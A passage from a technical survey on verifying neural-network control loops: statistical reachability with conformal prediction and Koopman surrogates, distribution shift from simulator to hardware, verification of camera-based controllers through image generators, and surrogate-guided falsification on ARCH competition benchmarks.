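Online calibration simulates runs around one reference. Offline calibration draws many references from the planner, with one starting state near each, and reuses the resulting bounds for any new reference from the same planner. The table gives the results for 100 calibration trajectories. The last column shows how much wider the sets are in a typical coordinate with offline calibration, calculated from the reported log-volumes assuming natural logarithms.

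| System | State variables | Steps | Target | Time, online | Measured coverage | Widening, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 0.315 s | 100% | 2.6× |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 100 | 99% | 0.404 s | 100% | 14.8× |
| 3D quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 0.675 s | 100% | 1.9× |
| Hopper | 11 | 225 | 99% | 10.98 s | 100% | 1.3× |
| Swimmer | 28 | 400 | 95% | 21.41 s | 99.5% | 1.4× |

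Computing the sets takes at most 0.6 seconds, even for the swimmer. Calibration takes nearly all the remaining time for the hopper and the swimmer. These times exclude training the model.

On the 3D quadcopter, an earlier method from the same group, which propagates bounds directly without a Koopman model, took 2,153 seconds and produced sets nearly three times as wide per coordinate as ScaRe-Kro's. But the earlier method gives a deterministic guarantee, while ScaRe-Kro allows one trajectory in a hundred to leave its sets. The speedup of about 3,200 times also depends on which method ScaRe-Kro is compared with. CORA needed only 33 seconds for the competition's quadrotor, although over 50 steps instead of 200.

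The hopper and the swimmer run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their planner, a neural network trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, only supplies the reference trajectories. The verified controller is the linear one, so the guarantee does not apply to the PPO network. If that network controlled the robot directly, the trajectories and errors would be different.

Conformal prediction does not require a linear controller, because it uses only trajectories. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) applies it to a quadcopter with twelve state variables and a neural controller. The surrogate is a network that maps the starting state directly to a whole trajectory of 100 steps. The reachable sets, computed with 20,000 calibration runs, have a 99.99% guarantee that applies to the loop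 with the original neural controller. Training took about two hours, and computing the sets took 160 seconds. Nath and colleagues tried this approach on their own quadcopter and got sets about four times as wide per coordinate as ScaRe-Kro's.

### Reading a measured coverage of 100%

The coverage of the error bound follows the same Beta distribution whatever the surrogate. The reachable sets can cover more trajectories than the bound does because they contain the surrogate's predictions from every starting state, so a trajectory whose error exceeds the bound often still lies inside them. Nath and colleagues instead take the 100% coverage with few calibration runs as a sign that their method needs less data than conformal prediction alone.

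When Hashemi and colleagues increased the noise in the quadcopter's simulation, a bound calibrated to hold in 70% of runs held in only 49.6% of the new ones. The inflated sets still contained every test trajectory. This coverage is good for safety, but it doesn't confirm the error bound, and a tighter verifier may remove the extra slack.

Measured coverage also varies by chance because the number of test runs is finite. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. Even 250 successes in 250 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true coverage of 98.8%.

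### Changed and worst-case starting states

In the tanh example, the bound from a typical calibration set holds for |x| up to 0.495 and fails between 0.495 and 0.5. Coverage is therefore 99% when starts are spread evenly over the initial set. It falls to 90% if they are spread evenly over |x| between 0.45 and 0.5, and the error exceeds the bound every time someone chooses x = 0.5. The first inflated set ends at 0.2295, so it seems to satisfy a limit of 0.23, but the true loop reaches 0.2303 from x = 0.5.

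*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this average, or *marginal*, coverage from *conditional* coverage, which must reach the chosen level for every input. In a deterministic loop, each start either meets the bound or doesn't, so its conditional coverage is 100% or 0%. Guaranteeing 99% conditional coverage at every start would therefore require proving that the bound holds in the worst case.

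A moderate change in the starting states is easier to handle. If no start becomes more than M times as likely as it was during calibration, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of M. In the example, restricting the starts to the outer tenth of the range makes them ten times as likely, and the failure probability rises from 1% to 10%. Weighted conformal prediction uses these likelihood ratios to correct the bound, but one usually has to estimate them. In a simulator, it is simpler to draw new calibration runs from the new starting distribution.

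The same issue affects ScaRe-Kro's offline calibration, which averages over references as well as starting states. A 99% guarantee would still hold if one reference in a hundred failed every time. For a robot that repeats one manoeuvre all day, online calibration around that manoeuvre is more informative.

No reweighting helps if the system visits states that never occurred in the data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, examine fixed sequences of inputs, including short ones produced by a learned policy, when only isolated one-step measurements of the real system exist. They prove that a deterministic method cannot have all three of these properties once a plan enters an unobserved region:

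- Its sets contain the trajectories of every system that fits the data.
- Its sets have finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the model's error away from the data.

The proof adds a bump to the error at a state between the measured ones. The bump can be arbitrarily high without changing any measurement.

In Huang and colleagues' car simulation, a bound calibrated on all 25 measurements contained 42.2% of the trajectories that entered unobserved regions, while one calibrated on all 400 contained only 4.5%. The additional data came from the same corridor, so they tightened the bound without adding information about the unobserved regions. Huang and colleagues' method requires a Lipschitz bound on the model's error and does not certify plans that enter those regions. But when they supplied a Lipschitz bound about 32 times too small, the data did not contradict it, and the method certified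 an unsafe plan.

### When the controller changes

Changing the controller changes which states the system visits, and therefore the model's errors. This creates a circular problem if the controller depends on the error bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) contains an example with one state x, which must not become negative. The true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, but the model is ẋ = u, so the model predicts motion in the wrong direction.

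The calibration controller always applies the same negative input. In the true system this makes x grow, so every run is safe, and conformal prediction gives a valid bound r on the model's error in these runs. The engineer then installs a safety filter that tries to keep x from becoming negative even if the model is wrong by r. It requires

u ≥ r − γx

where γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly x may approach zero. Near zero, the filter must choose a positive input. The model predicts that x will rise, but in the true system x falls below zero. At x = 0, the model's error is 2u, which is at least twice the margin r. Increasing r doesn't help, because it also increases the input and with it the error.

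To avoid this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in small stages. At each stage, they collect new trajectories with the current controller and compute a bound on the error, adding an allowance for how much the error could grow under the next controller. The allowance comes from an analysis of how sensitive the closed-loop trajectories are to the update, so the guarantee also depends on that analysis. They show that safety and stability carry over from each stage to the next with the chosen probability.

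Verifying a finished network avoids the circularity, because the network doesn't depend on the error bound. The engineer freezes the network, collects calibration trajectories with it, and repeats the calibration after any further training. ScaRe-Kro's controller gains don't depend on the error bound either, but its offline bounds depend on the planner. Retraining the PPO network changes the distribution of reference trajectories, so the old bounds are no longer guaranteed.

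### When the hardware differs from the simulator

All five ScaRe-Kro tests use simulated systems, so the statistical guarantees hold for the simulator. On a real machine, the errors will have a different distribution.

Hashemi and colleagues account for such differences by assuming a limit τ on the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of trajectories. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If a bound fails with probability δ in the simulator, it fails with probability at most δ + τ on the hardware. With τ = 0.225, calibrating for 99.5% coverage in the simulator therefore guarantees 77% coverage on the hardware.

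The test used a Van der Pol oscillator running backwards in time, which makes it unstable, and a second, noisier simulation in place of the hardware. The sets calibrated for 99.5% contained 95.9% of the new trajectories, well above the guaranteed 77%. Sets calibrated for 77% without the correction contained only 56.5%.

With this correction, a 99% guarantee is possible only if τ is below 1%. The correction also requires a value for τ. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the actual shift by comparing 300,000 trajectories from each simulation. Someone with even a few hundred runs on the real machine could calibrate on them directly and would not need τ, but collecting those runs would mean operating the machine with an unverified controller.

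Total variation can also be a poor measure of the change. Suppose every error on the hardware is 0.001 larger than in the simulator. If the simulated errors take only a few distinct values, the two distributions may not overlap. Then τ is 1 and the correction gives no useful bound, although adding 0.001 to the original bound would be enough. The *Lévy–Prokhorov distance* handles this case by allowing all values to move slightly and a small share of the probability to move anywhere. The corrected bound uses a higher quantile of the scores and adds a fixed margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) extends this result from average coverage to a guarantee that holds with high probability for a single calibration set, but the size of the permitted shift is still an assumption.

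Other methods try to reduce the shift instead of only allowing for it. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outputs depend on them. For a robot, these correspond to different starting states and different physics. The method reweights the data and learns a representation in which the distributions are closer. On six datasets, it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case correction. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate data for a changed environment and a robust conformal bound to cover the generator's errors. The tests also take place in a simulator.

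Work on hardware has begun. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) bounds the tracking error of a closed loop whose controller relies on an imperfect Koopman model, and includes real-world validation. The bound covers whole trajectories, whereas an earlier conformal method for Koopman control covered only the prediction of the next state. Runs on the machine include its real delays and friction, but the bound still assumes that later runs resemble the calibration runs, so the engineer needs new calibration data once the battery ages or a propeller chips.

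## Controllers that read camera images

A verifier needs the set of images possible in a given state to bound the output of a controller that steers by camera, but no equation gives this set. A picture of a car five metres ahead also depends on the car's shape and colour, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that a requirement about "all images with a car five metres ahead" is therefore hard to state mathematically. Geometric camera models help in simple scenes such as a marked runway, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues know of no established method for the wide range of images a real system may encounter.

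To avoid the problem, researchers can replace the camera with a network that generates images, or replace the image-based controller with small networks that take the state as input.

### Drawing the images with a network

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) presents the first approach for an aircraft that taxis using a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state is its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A perception network estimates both from the image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

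To replace the camera, they trained a *conditional generative adversarial network* (cGAN) on images labelled with the state. Its generator turns the state and a few random numbers, called *latent variables*, into an image. The latent variables represent everything that can differ between images taken in the same state. A second network learns to distinguish the generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce images that this network mistakes for recorded ones.

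The generator's output is the perception network's input, so the two can run as one network. For the aircraft, this network has four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables), and the image is one of its hidden layers. A verifier can bound the steering angle over a range of these inputs without anyone describing a set of images. To keep the network small, Katz and colleagues shrank the camera's 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 grey pixels and trained a simpler network to imitate the generator.

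The analysis then tracks transitions between 128 × 128 cells of the state space, much like the cell-based method in the first section. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle, and the plant's equations turn this bound into a box of possible next states. Every cell the box touches counts as reachable.

### Composing the plant and unrolling the loop

This calculation loses precision in two places. It combines the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, although a controller that steers back towards the line gives a smaller angle when the heading error is larger. It also rounds the resulting box up to whole cells at every step.

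Cai and colleagues reduce the first loss by *composition*, which means adding the plant's equations to the network so that the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps the link between state and command. When they added the equations as an extra layer, the verifier failed on the aircraft because its initial, loose bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. They instead used a tool that computes the network's exact output sets, together with a linear approximation of the plant and a bound on the approximation's error.

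To reduce the second loss, they *unroll* the loop by chaining several copies of the generator, controller and plant into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end of the chain.

Starting from a single cell, the earlier method reaches 55 cells after two steps, composition reaches 40, and composition with two-step unrolling reaches 25. From the full initial set, all three methods show that the aircraft settles in a region around the centre line. This region has 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and unrolling. Unrolling two steps took 3,955 machine-hours instead of 51, partly because each extra step adds two latent variables. In a harder variant of the task, with cells twice as wide in each direction, only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

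In the second test, a car must stop before it reaches a stationary car. The controller reads the distance from a 32 × 32 image, receives the speed directly and sets the brakes 20 times per second. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. For grey images, simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells. Of the rest, composition alone proved none safe, two-step unrolling 384, and three-step unrolling 2,669.

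Composition alone fails because of rounding. Each cell covers 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. A car 59.4 metres from the obstacle, moving at 0.3 metres per second, travels 1.5 centimetres in one step, just enough to enter the next cell. The computed set must then include every position in that cell, with the car still moving at 0.3 metres per second. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the set reaches the obstacle, although the modelled car would stop within 3 centimetres.

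A lower control frequency means fewer roundings, which leaves fewer cells undecided:

| Images | Control frequency | Analysis | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 20 Hz | Three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey | 10 Hz | Three steps unrolled | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| Grey | 5 Hz | Three steps unrolled | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |
| Colour | 10 Hz | Three steps unrolled | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
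| Grey | 20 Hz | Combined methods, 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new generator | 20 Hz | Combined methods, 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The slower loops are different systems, so their proofs say nothing about the loop at 20 Hz.

Cai and colleagues' detailed results for the braking test support a weaker claim than the one in their summary, that the earlier method proves no state safe on a system with 24 times as many image outputs. The factor of 24 applies to the colour images, which have 3,072 values instead of the aircraft's 128, and for those even composition without unrolling proves 390 cells safe. Composition without unrolling proves no cells safe for the grey images at 20 Hz, which have 8 times as many values as the aircraft's. Cai and colleagues infer that the earlier method would also fail there, because its sets are looser.

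The last two rows of the table come from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026). They used the same generator for the grey images and decided every cell in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 3,867 more cells safe. They settled 2,208 of these by computing reachable sets forwards, one step at a time, and 551 by tightening and splitting that analysis. They settled another 1,105 by working backwards, computing the reachable set up to an intermediate step and then showing that no state in it can reach a collision in the remaining time. Unrolling settled only three of the cells that forward analysis had left open, and they do not yet know why it helps so little.

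For the colour images, they changed both the generator and the perception network. The original perception network uses attention, which is hard to bound. It is more accurate than the replacement, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38, but in 10 GPU-hours they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the replacement. Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones they had not yet analysed.

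### How much of the real camera a generator covers

All these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Suppose the car from the first section approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop, and starts braking when its perception network estimates the distance at 40 metres. If the network overestimates distances by five metres at dusk, the car starts braking at 35 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A proof based on a generator that draws only daylight images would not cover this case.

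*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) states the condition that would close this gap. Let h(x, ω) be the real image in state x under conditions ω, and g(x, z) the generated image with latent variables z. For every x and ω, there must be a z with

|h(x, ω) − g(x, z)| ≤ ε

If the controller has Lipschitz constant L_C, its commands for these two images differ by at most L_C·ε. The loop's one-step error is then at most L_u·L_C·ε, and inflation works as before. But the condition is an assumption that is hard to check because it covers every possible image.

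The matching z must also lie in the range the verifier covered. Cai and colleagues describe the braking generator's four latent variables as standard normal but limit each to ±0.01 during verification. A random draw of all four variables falls within these limits about four times in a billion, so their proofs cover only a tiny part of the variation the generator can produce.

Akinwande and colleagues use an image generator, which they call a *world model*. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as one that describes the lighting. A range of latent values therefore corresponds to a stated range of conditions. The latent variables can only rescale and shift the image's channels, so they can darken a scene but can't add a second car. The researchers compared the generators' output with images not used in training, using structural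 similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error (root mean square) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Network imitating the cGAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | cGAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
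| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models match the camera images more closely in every case, but these figures are averages, while ε has to cover the worst image. Even the average error is too large for the condition above to be useful. For the grey braking images, an error of 0.167 over 1,024 pixels is a distance of 0.167·√1024, or about 5.3. The brake command ranges only from 0 to 1, so the bound L_C·ε is uninformative once L_C exceeds 0.19. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

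A generated image can differ from the real one in some pixels, as long as the controller gives nearly the same command for both. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train the generator for this by penalising differences in the command and giving more weight to pixels that affect it. On the mountain-car task described earlier, a generator trained without the penalty on commands had a slightly lower pixel error than one trained with it, but its command error was 13 times as large. Its trajectories deviated from the true ones by an average of 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% with the penalty. Realistic images are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate loop behaves like the real one.

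Geng, Li and colleagues use a generator with no latent variables. They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning need wide ranges, which makes the set of generated images much larger than the set the camera produces. On four tasks, removing these variables and training the generator for the controller's command made the computed bounds on how well the closed loop meets its requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

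A generator without latent variables works well if each state always gives the same image, as in simple simulated games. Outdoors, it has to represent the same state at noon and at dusk with a single image. If the two real images are a distance D apart, the generated one must be at least D/2 away from one of them, so training cannot reduce ε below D/2. On the braking task, which has the most complex images of the four tasks, the average trajectory error was 4.45% of the state range, only slightly better than the 5.26% of a cGAN.

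*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves images out and assumes only that the estimated state differs from the true one by a bounded error. For the taxiing aircraft, it computes all states from which some sequence of such errors could lead to failure. The result covers any camera and weather for which the error bound holds. But someone still has to establish that bound, and a bound that covers all conditions may be so large that no state can be proved safe.

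### Replacing the image controller with small networks

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, avoid modelling the camera by replacing the image controller with small networks that read the state directly. They train these networks to imitate the image controller, compute reachable sets for them, and enlarge the sets by a statistical bound on the difference between the networks and the original controller. The method needs images recorded together with the true states, which an engineer could collect in a test facility with extra sensors. It also assumes that a given state always produces the same image.

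Each small network has two layers of 20 neurons, and training keeps its Lipschitz constant low, as for the distilled controllers described earlier. A single small network rarely imitates the image controller well everywhere, so they divide the initial set and train different networks for different parts. POLAR then computes the reachable sets. There are two ways to measure how far the small networks are from the original:

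- The *trajectory-based discrepancy* compares the states that the two loops reach. Both loops start from the same state, and the score is the largest distance between them at any step. Conformal prediction turns the scores from many runs into a bound, and each reachable set grows by that bound.
- The *action-based discrepancy* compares the commands. The score is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands during a run. The verifier widens the small network's output range by the resulting bound at every step, before it computes the plant's next state.

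The action-based sets tend to be looser because the slack from the action bound accumulates from step to step, whereas the trajectory bound enlarges each set only once.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues' definition of the action-based discrepancy also has a subtle problem. It compares each controller's command at the state its own loop has reached, and these states can differ. This is enough if the verifier treats the state and the command as independent, but POLAR keeps the dependence between them, so the two commands have to be compared at the same state. The algorithm in the paper's appendix does this.

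The method was tested on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, the mountain car and the cart-pole. Their initial sets were divided into 64, 72 and 625 regions respectively, with 60 calibration runs in each region. With 60 runs, conformal prediction uses the third-largest score for a 95% bound. To estimate which small cells of the initial set are truly safe, ten simulations were run from each cell, and a cell counted as safe if all ten reached the goal. The table gives the share of these safe cells that each method verified. The first method applies conformal prediction directly to the image controller, without computing reachable sets.

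| Task | Conformal prediction alone | Trajectory bound, one network | Trajectory bound, several | Action bound, one network | Action bound, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 10.5% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 72.4% |

The trajectory bound with several networks verified more than conformal prediction alone did on every task. Using several networks helped the action bound most, because a single network could not match the image controller's commands closely enough.

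Some of the cells that the methods declared safe were unsafe. For the mountain car, the trajectory bound with several networks was wrong for about 2% of the cells it declared safe, within the 5% that the method allows.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues also added random noise to the state before drawing each image, which breaks the assumption that a state always gives the same image. At the larger of the two noise levels they report, the trajectory bound verified 52.7% of the pendulum's safe cells instead of 79.4%, but all the cells it verified were in fact safe.

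Their proofs rely on conformal prediction, which guarantees only that a single new trajectory, from a randomly drawn start, stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%. They don't establish the theorems' stronger statement that, with the same probability, the enlarged sets contain the true reachable sets, and so every possible trajectory. In the earlier tanh loop, for example, a typical bound of this kind holds for 99% of starts but fails at the edge of the initial set.

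Dividing the initial set makes this worse. If the bounds for 64 regions each held independently with 95% probability, all of them would hold only about 4% of the time.

The statistical guarantee, unlike a proof about a generator, applies to the original controller with the camera used for calibration, which in these tests was a simulator's renderer. On a real car, calibrating in daylight would give no guarantee at dusk, even for the same starting states.

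An engineer could also calibrate a generator this way. The engineer would compare the controller's commands for the real and generated images at each state in whole recorded runs, then widen the joined network's output range by the resulting bound. The proof would then apply to the real camera with the chosen probability, but only in conditions like those of the recordings.

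## Using a surrogate to search for failures

Searching for failures, known as *falsification*, doesn't require a bound on the surrogate's error. A solver searches the surrogate for a starting state and inputs that appear to cause a failure, and the engineer then simulates the original loop, including the network, to check whether they do. If the simulation also fails, the counterexample is genuine, however inaccurate the surrogate is.

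The search only requires running the loop and recording its outputs. The network can be large or recurrent (with memory that carries from step to step) because the search doesn't need to bound it.

### Scoring a run

Falsification tools often check requirements that an unsafe set can't easily express, such as "after every disturbance, the error must settle within two seconds". They write them in *signal temporal logic* (STL). An STL formula starts from conditions of the form μ(y(t)) > 0 on the output y at time t. It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators that refer to a time window [a, b] counted from the current moment:

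- □[a,b] φ ("always") means that φ holds throughout the window.
- ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at some time in the window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some time in the window and φ holds up to then.

A search also needs a measure of how close a run came to a violation. This measure, called *robustness*, is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the usual rules. A single condition has robustness μ(y(t)), and "not" reverses the sign. "And" and "always" take the smallest value, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. If the gap between two cars must always exceed 10 metres and its smallest value in a run is 12.5 metres, the robustness is 2.5.

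One standard benchmark has a neural controller that keeps a levitating magnet at a reference position Ref, which changes during the run. Its requirement is

□[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > α + β|Ref| → ◇[0,2] □[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < α + β|Ref| )

with α = 0.005 and β = 0.03. Whenever the position error exceeds the tolerance between seconds 1 and 37, it must drop below the tolerance within two seconds and stay there for one second. At a reference position of 2, the tolerance is 0.065.

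### The Koopman search loop

Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, search for violations as follows:

1. Simulate the original loop and record the run.
2. Fit a linear Koopman model to all the runs recorded so far. Its input is the signal from outside the loop, such as the magnet's reference position, while the network's commands stay inside the model.
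3. Compute the model's reachable set for all permitted starting states and input signals.
4. Write the robustness of the requirement as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.
5. Solve it for the trajectory in the reachable set with the lowest robustness.
6. Run the original loop with that trajectory's starting state and inputs. If the run violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise, add it to the data and go back to step 2.

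The program can be linear because every state along a model trajectory is a linear function of the unknowns, namely the inputs and the β's that describe the initial lifted set. The whole numbers are needed for the minimum in "always". Suppose x_k must not exceed c at any step from 1 to T. The robustness r is the smallest of the margins c − x_k, so the solver has to choose the step at which the trajectory should come closest to the limit. It does this with variables b_k that are 0 or 1:

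r ≥ (c − x_k) − M(1 − b_k) for every k, and b₁ + … + b_T = 1

M is a large number, so the first condition has an effect only at the step where b_k = 1. Minimising r then finds the trajectory and step with the smallest margin. "Eventually" doesn't need the variables b_k, because requiring r ≥ c − x_k at every step already makes the smallest possible r equal to the largest margin.

Nested formulas like the magnet's need many binary variables, and the solution time can grow exponentially with their number. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) identify this as the method's bottleneck and develop a faster version in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*.

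The models are much cruder than those used for reachability analysis. FReaK, the tool that implements the method, uses at most 20 random Fourier features (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*), compared with the 70 to 131 observables in the earlier reachability tests. Its time step usually equals the spacing of the points that define the input signal, so with 10 points over 100 seconds, the model predicts the state only every 10 seconds. A model this coarse would rarely support a proof, but here a detailed simulation checks any failure it predicts.

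Kötz and colleagues train a neural network to represent the differential equation, convert the network into an explicit formula, and search for the worst input with a gradient-based optimiser. They avoid linear models, which they say handle periodic orbits and multiple equilibria poorly. On competition benchmarks, they report needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisation methods that don't model the dynamics. However, a gradient-based optimiser can stop at a local minimum, whereas a mixed-integer solver can find the lowest robustness over the whole linear model.

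### Why a poor surrogate can still find failures

The surrogate's predictions can be far off as long as it identifies the right trajectory as the worst. Suppose the one-state tanh loop starts with x between 0 and 4.5, and x must fall below 2 within two steps. The worst start for the surrogate 0.4x is 4.5. As described earlier, the surrogate falls from there to 0.72 in two steps, while the original loop rises to 4.72. The predicted robustness is 1.28, but the true robustness is −2.5, so the first simulation of the original loop, started from 4.5, finds the failure.

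The surrogate can also lead the search to the wrong trajectory. For example, suppose a plant and its network together give x⁺ = sin(3x), x starts between 0 and 1, and the next state must not exceed 0.95. The observables are x and x², and the only recorded step starts from x = 0.3.

| Steps used for the fit | Worst start on the surrogate | Predicted next state | True next state |
|---|---|---|---|
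| From 0.3 | 1 | 3.11 | 0.14 |
| From 0.3 and 1 | 0.52 | 0.954 | 1.000 |

The first candidate is spurious. After refitting, the surrogate is 3.67x − 3.53x², which is largest near x = 0.52, and a simulation from there confirms a violation. The spurious candidate was useful because it revealed an error that affected the search. A randomly chosen run might have fallen where the surrogate was already accurate or where a violation was unlikely.

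Refitting can't help if the observables are too limited. With x as the only observable, the second fit is 0.345x, which is still largest at x = 1, so the search would keep simulating the same initial state. More observables would solve this. NNFal, a tool that uses a neural network as its surrogate, instead adds constraints that exclude the refuted counterexample from the next search.

### Results on the competition benchmarks

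Bak and colleagues evaluated their method on all 19 benchmarks from the 2022 ARCH falsification competition. On 16 of them, it needed fewer simulations on average than every participating tool. It also reliably found violations on three benchmarks where no participating tool did so consistently.

FReaK first entered the competition in 2024. Participants run their own tools ten times per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*). The organisers then check the submitted counterexamples for the benchmarks their software supports. FReaK's figures are the same in the 2025 report, so they probably come from the same runs.

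Most benchmarks have two versions. In the first, each team chooses the form of the input signals within given limits. In the second, the form is fixed. For example, the magnet's reference position must consist of three constant segments. In the first version, FReaK found violations in all ten runs for 21 of 22 requirements and needed the fewest simulations on average for 20 of them.

The table gives the 2025 results for the loops with neural controllers. These include the magnet and a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds. The averages cover only successful runs.

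| Requirement | Inputs | FReaK, successful runs | FReaK, average simulations | Lowest average of another tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, β = 0.03 | free | 10 of 10 | 2.0 | 15.2 (10 of 10) |
| Magnet, β = 0.03 | fixed | 10 of 10 | 37.2 | 58.0 (10 of 10) |
| Magnet, β = 0.04 | free | 10 of 10 | 30.9 | 237.5 (8 of 10) |
| Magnet, β = 0.04 | fixed | 10 of 10 | 534.0 | 62.5 (2 of 10) |
| Magnet, rise and settle | free | 10 of 10 | 192.3 | no violation found |
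| Magnet, rise and settle | fixed | 10 of 10 | 165.3 | 61.9 (10 of 10) |
| Steam condenser | free | 10 of 10 | 45.1 | no violation found |

The magnet requirement is fairly easy to violate, since random inputs did so after only 38.6 simulations on average. This makes FReaK's result of two simulations less impressive than it looks. Part of FReaK's advantage may also come from its choice of input signals, as its lead is much smaller with fixed inputs.

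Setting β to 0.04 widens the tolerance, which makes violations rarer. With fixed inputs, two other tools then averaged fewer simulations than FReaK in their successful runs. The one in the table averaged 62.5 but failed in eight of its ten runs, and the other averaged 237.5 but failed in two. If an engineer restarts a tool after each failure, and each failed run uses all 1,500 simulations, the expected total is 62.5 + 1,500 · 0.8/0.2 = 6,062.5 simulations for the tool in the table and 237.5 + 1,500 · 0.2/0.8 = 612.5 for the other, compared with 534 for FReaK.

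The number of simulations also leaves out the time spent fitting models and solving optimisation problems. It is therefore a good measure of total computing time when simulations are slow, as with some industrial models that take hours per run. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner in 2025 because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. FReaK did not take part in the 2026 competition (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

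### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no violation shows only that the simulated runs were safe. For example, on the steam condenser with free inputs, FReaK found violations after 45 simulations on average, while every other tool with a reported result found none in any of its runs.

The holdout method described earlier would bound the share of violating runs at 0.2% after 1,500 independent random runs with no failure. That bound doesn't apply to a search guided by a surrogate, because each run depends on the earlier ones.

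Part-X, one method in the competition, estimates the share of possible inputs that cause a violation. The 2025 results give reason to distrust its estimates. For a requirement on a line of five cars, with fixed inputs, Part-X found no violation and reported an upper bound of zero on this share at 95% confidence, but FReaK found violations in all ten runs. For a gear-change requirement, Part-X found violations in all ten runs but still reported an upper bound of zero. Khandait and colleagues say they refrain from analysing these results in depth.

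### Combining search and proof

With an error bound, the same optimisation can also prove safety. Robustness is calculated using only minima, maxima and changes of sign, so if the surrogate's value for each condition is within e of the true value at every time, its robustness is also within e of the true robustness. If the lowest robustness over the surrogate's reachable set is greater than e, the original loop always meets the requirement. Otherwise, the engineer simulates the worst trajectory and gets either a real counterexample or new data.

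The Koopman model of the two-state loop with the linear controller can serve as a surrogate for the loop with the network u = −0.3·tanh(x₂). On the initial set used earlier, the surrogate's x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.2948 after two steps, and a simple bound on its error is 0.0072.

- If the limit is 0.31, the margin is 0.0152. This is more than the error bound, so the original loop is safe.
- If the limit is 0.2955, the margin is only 0.0007. A simulation from the surrogate's worst start finds the violation described earlier, with a sum of 0.2959.

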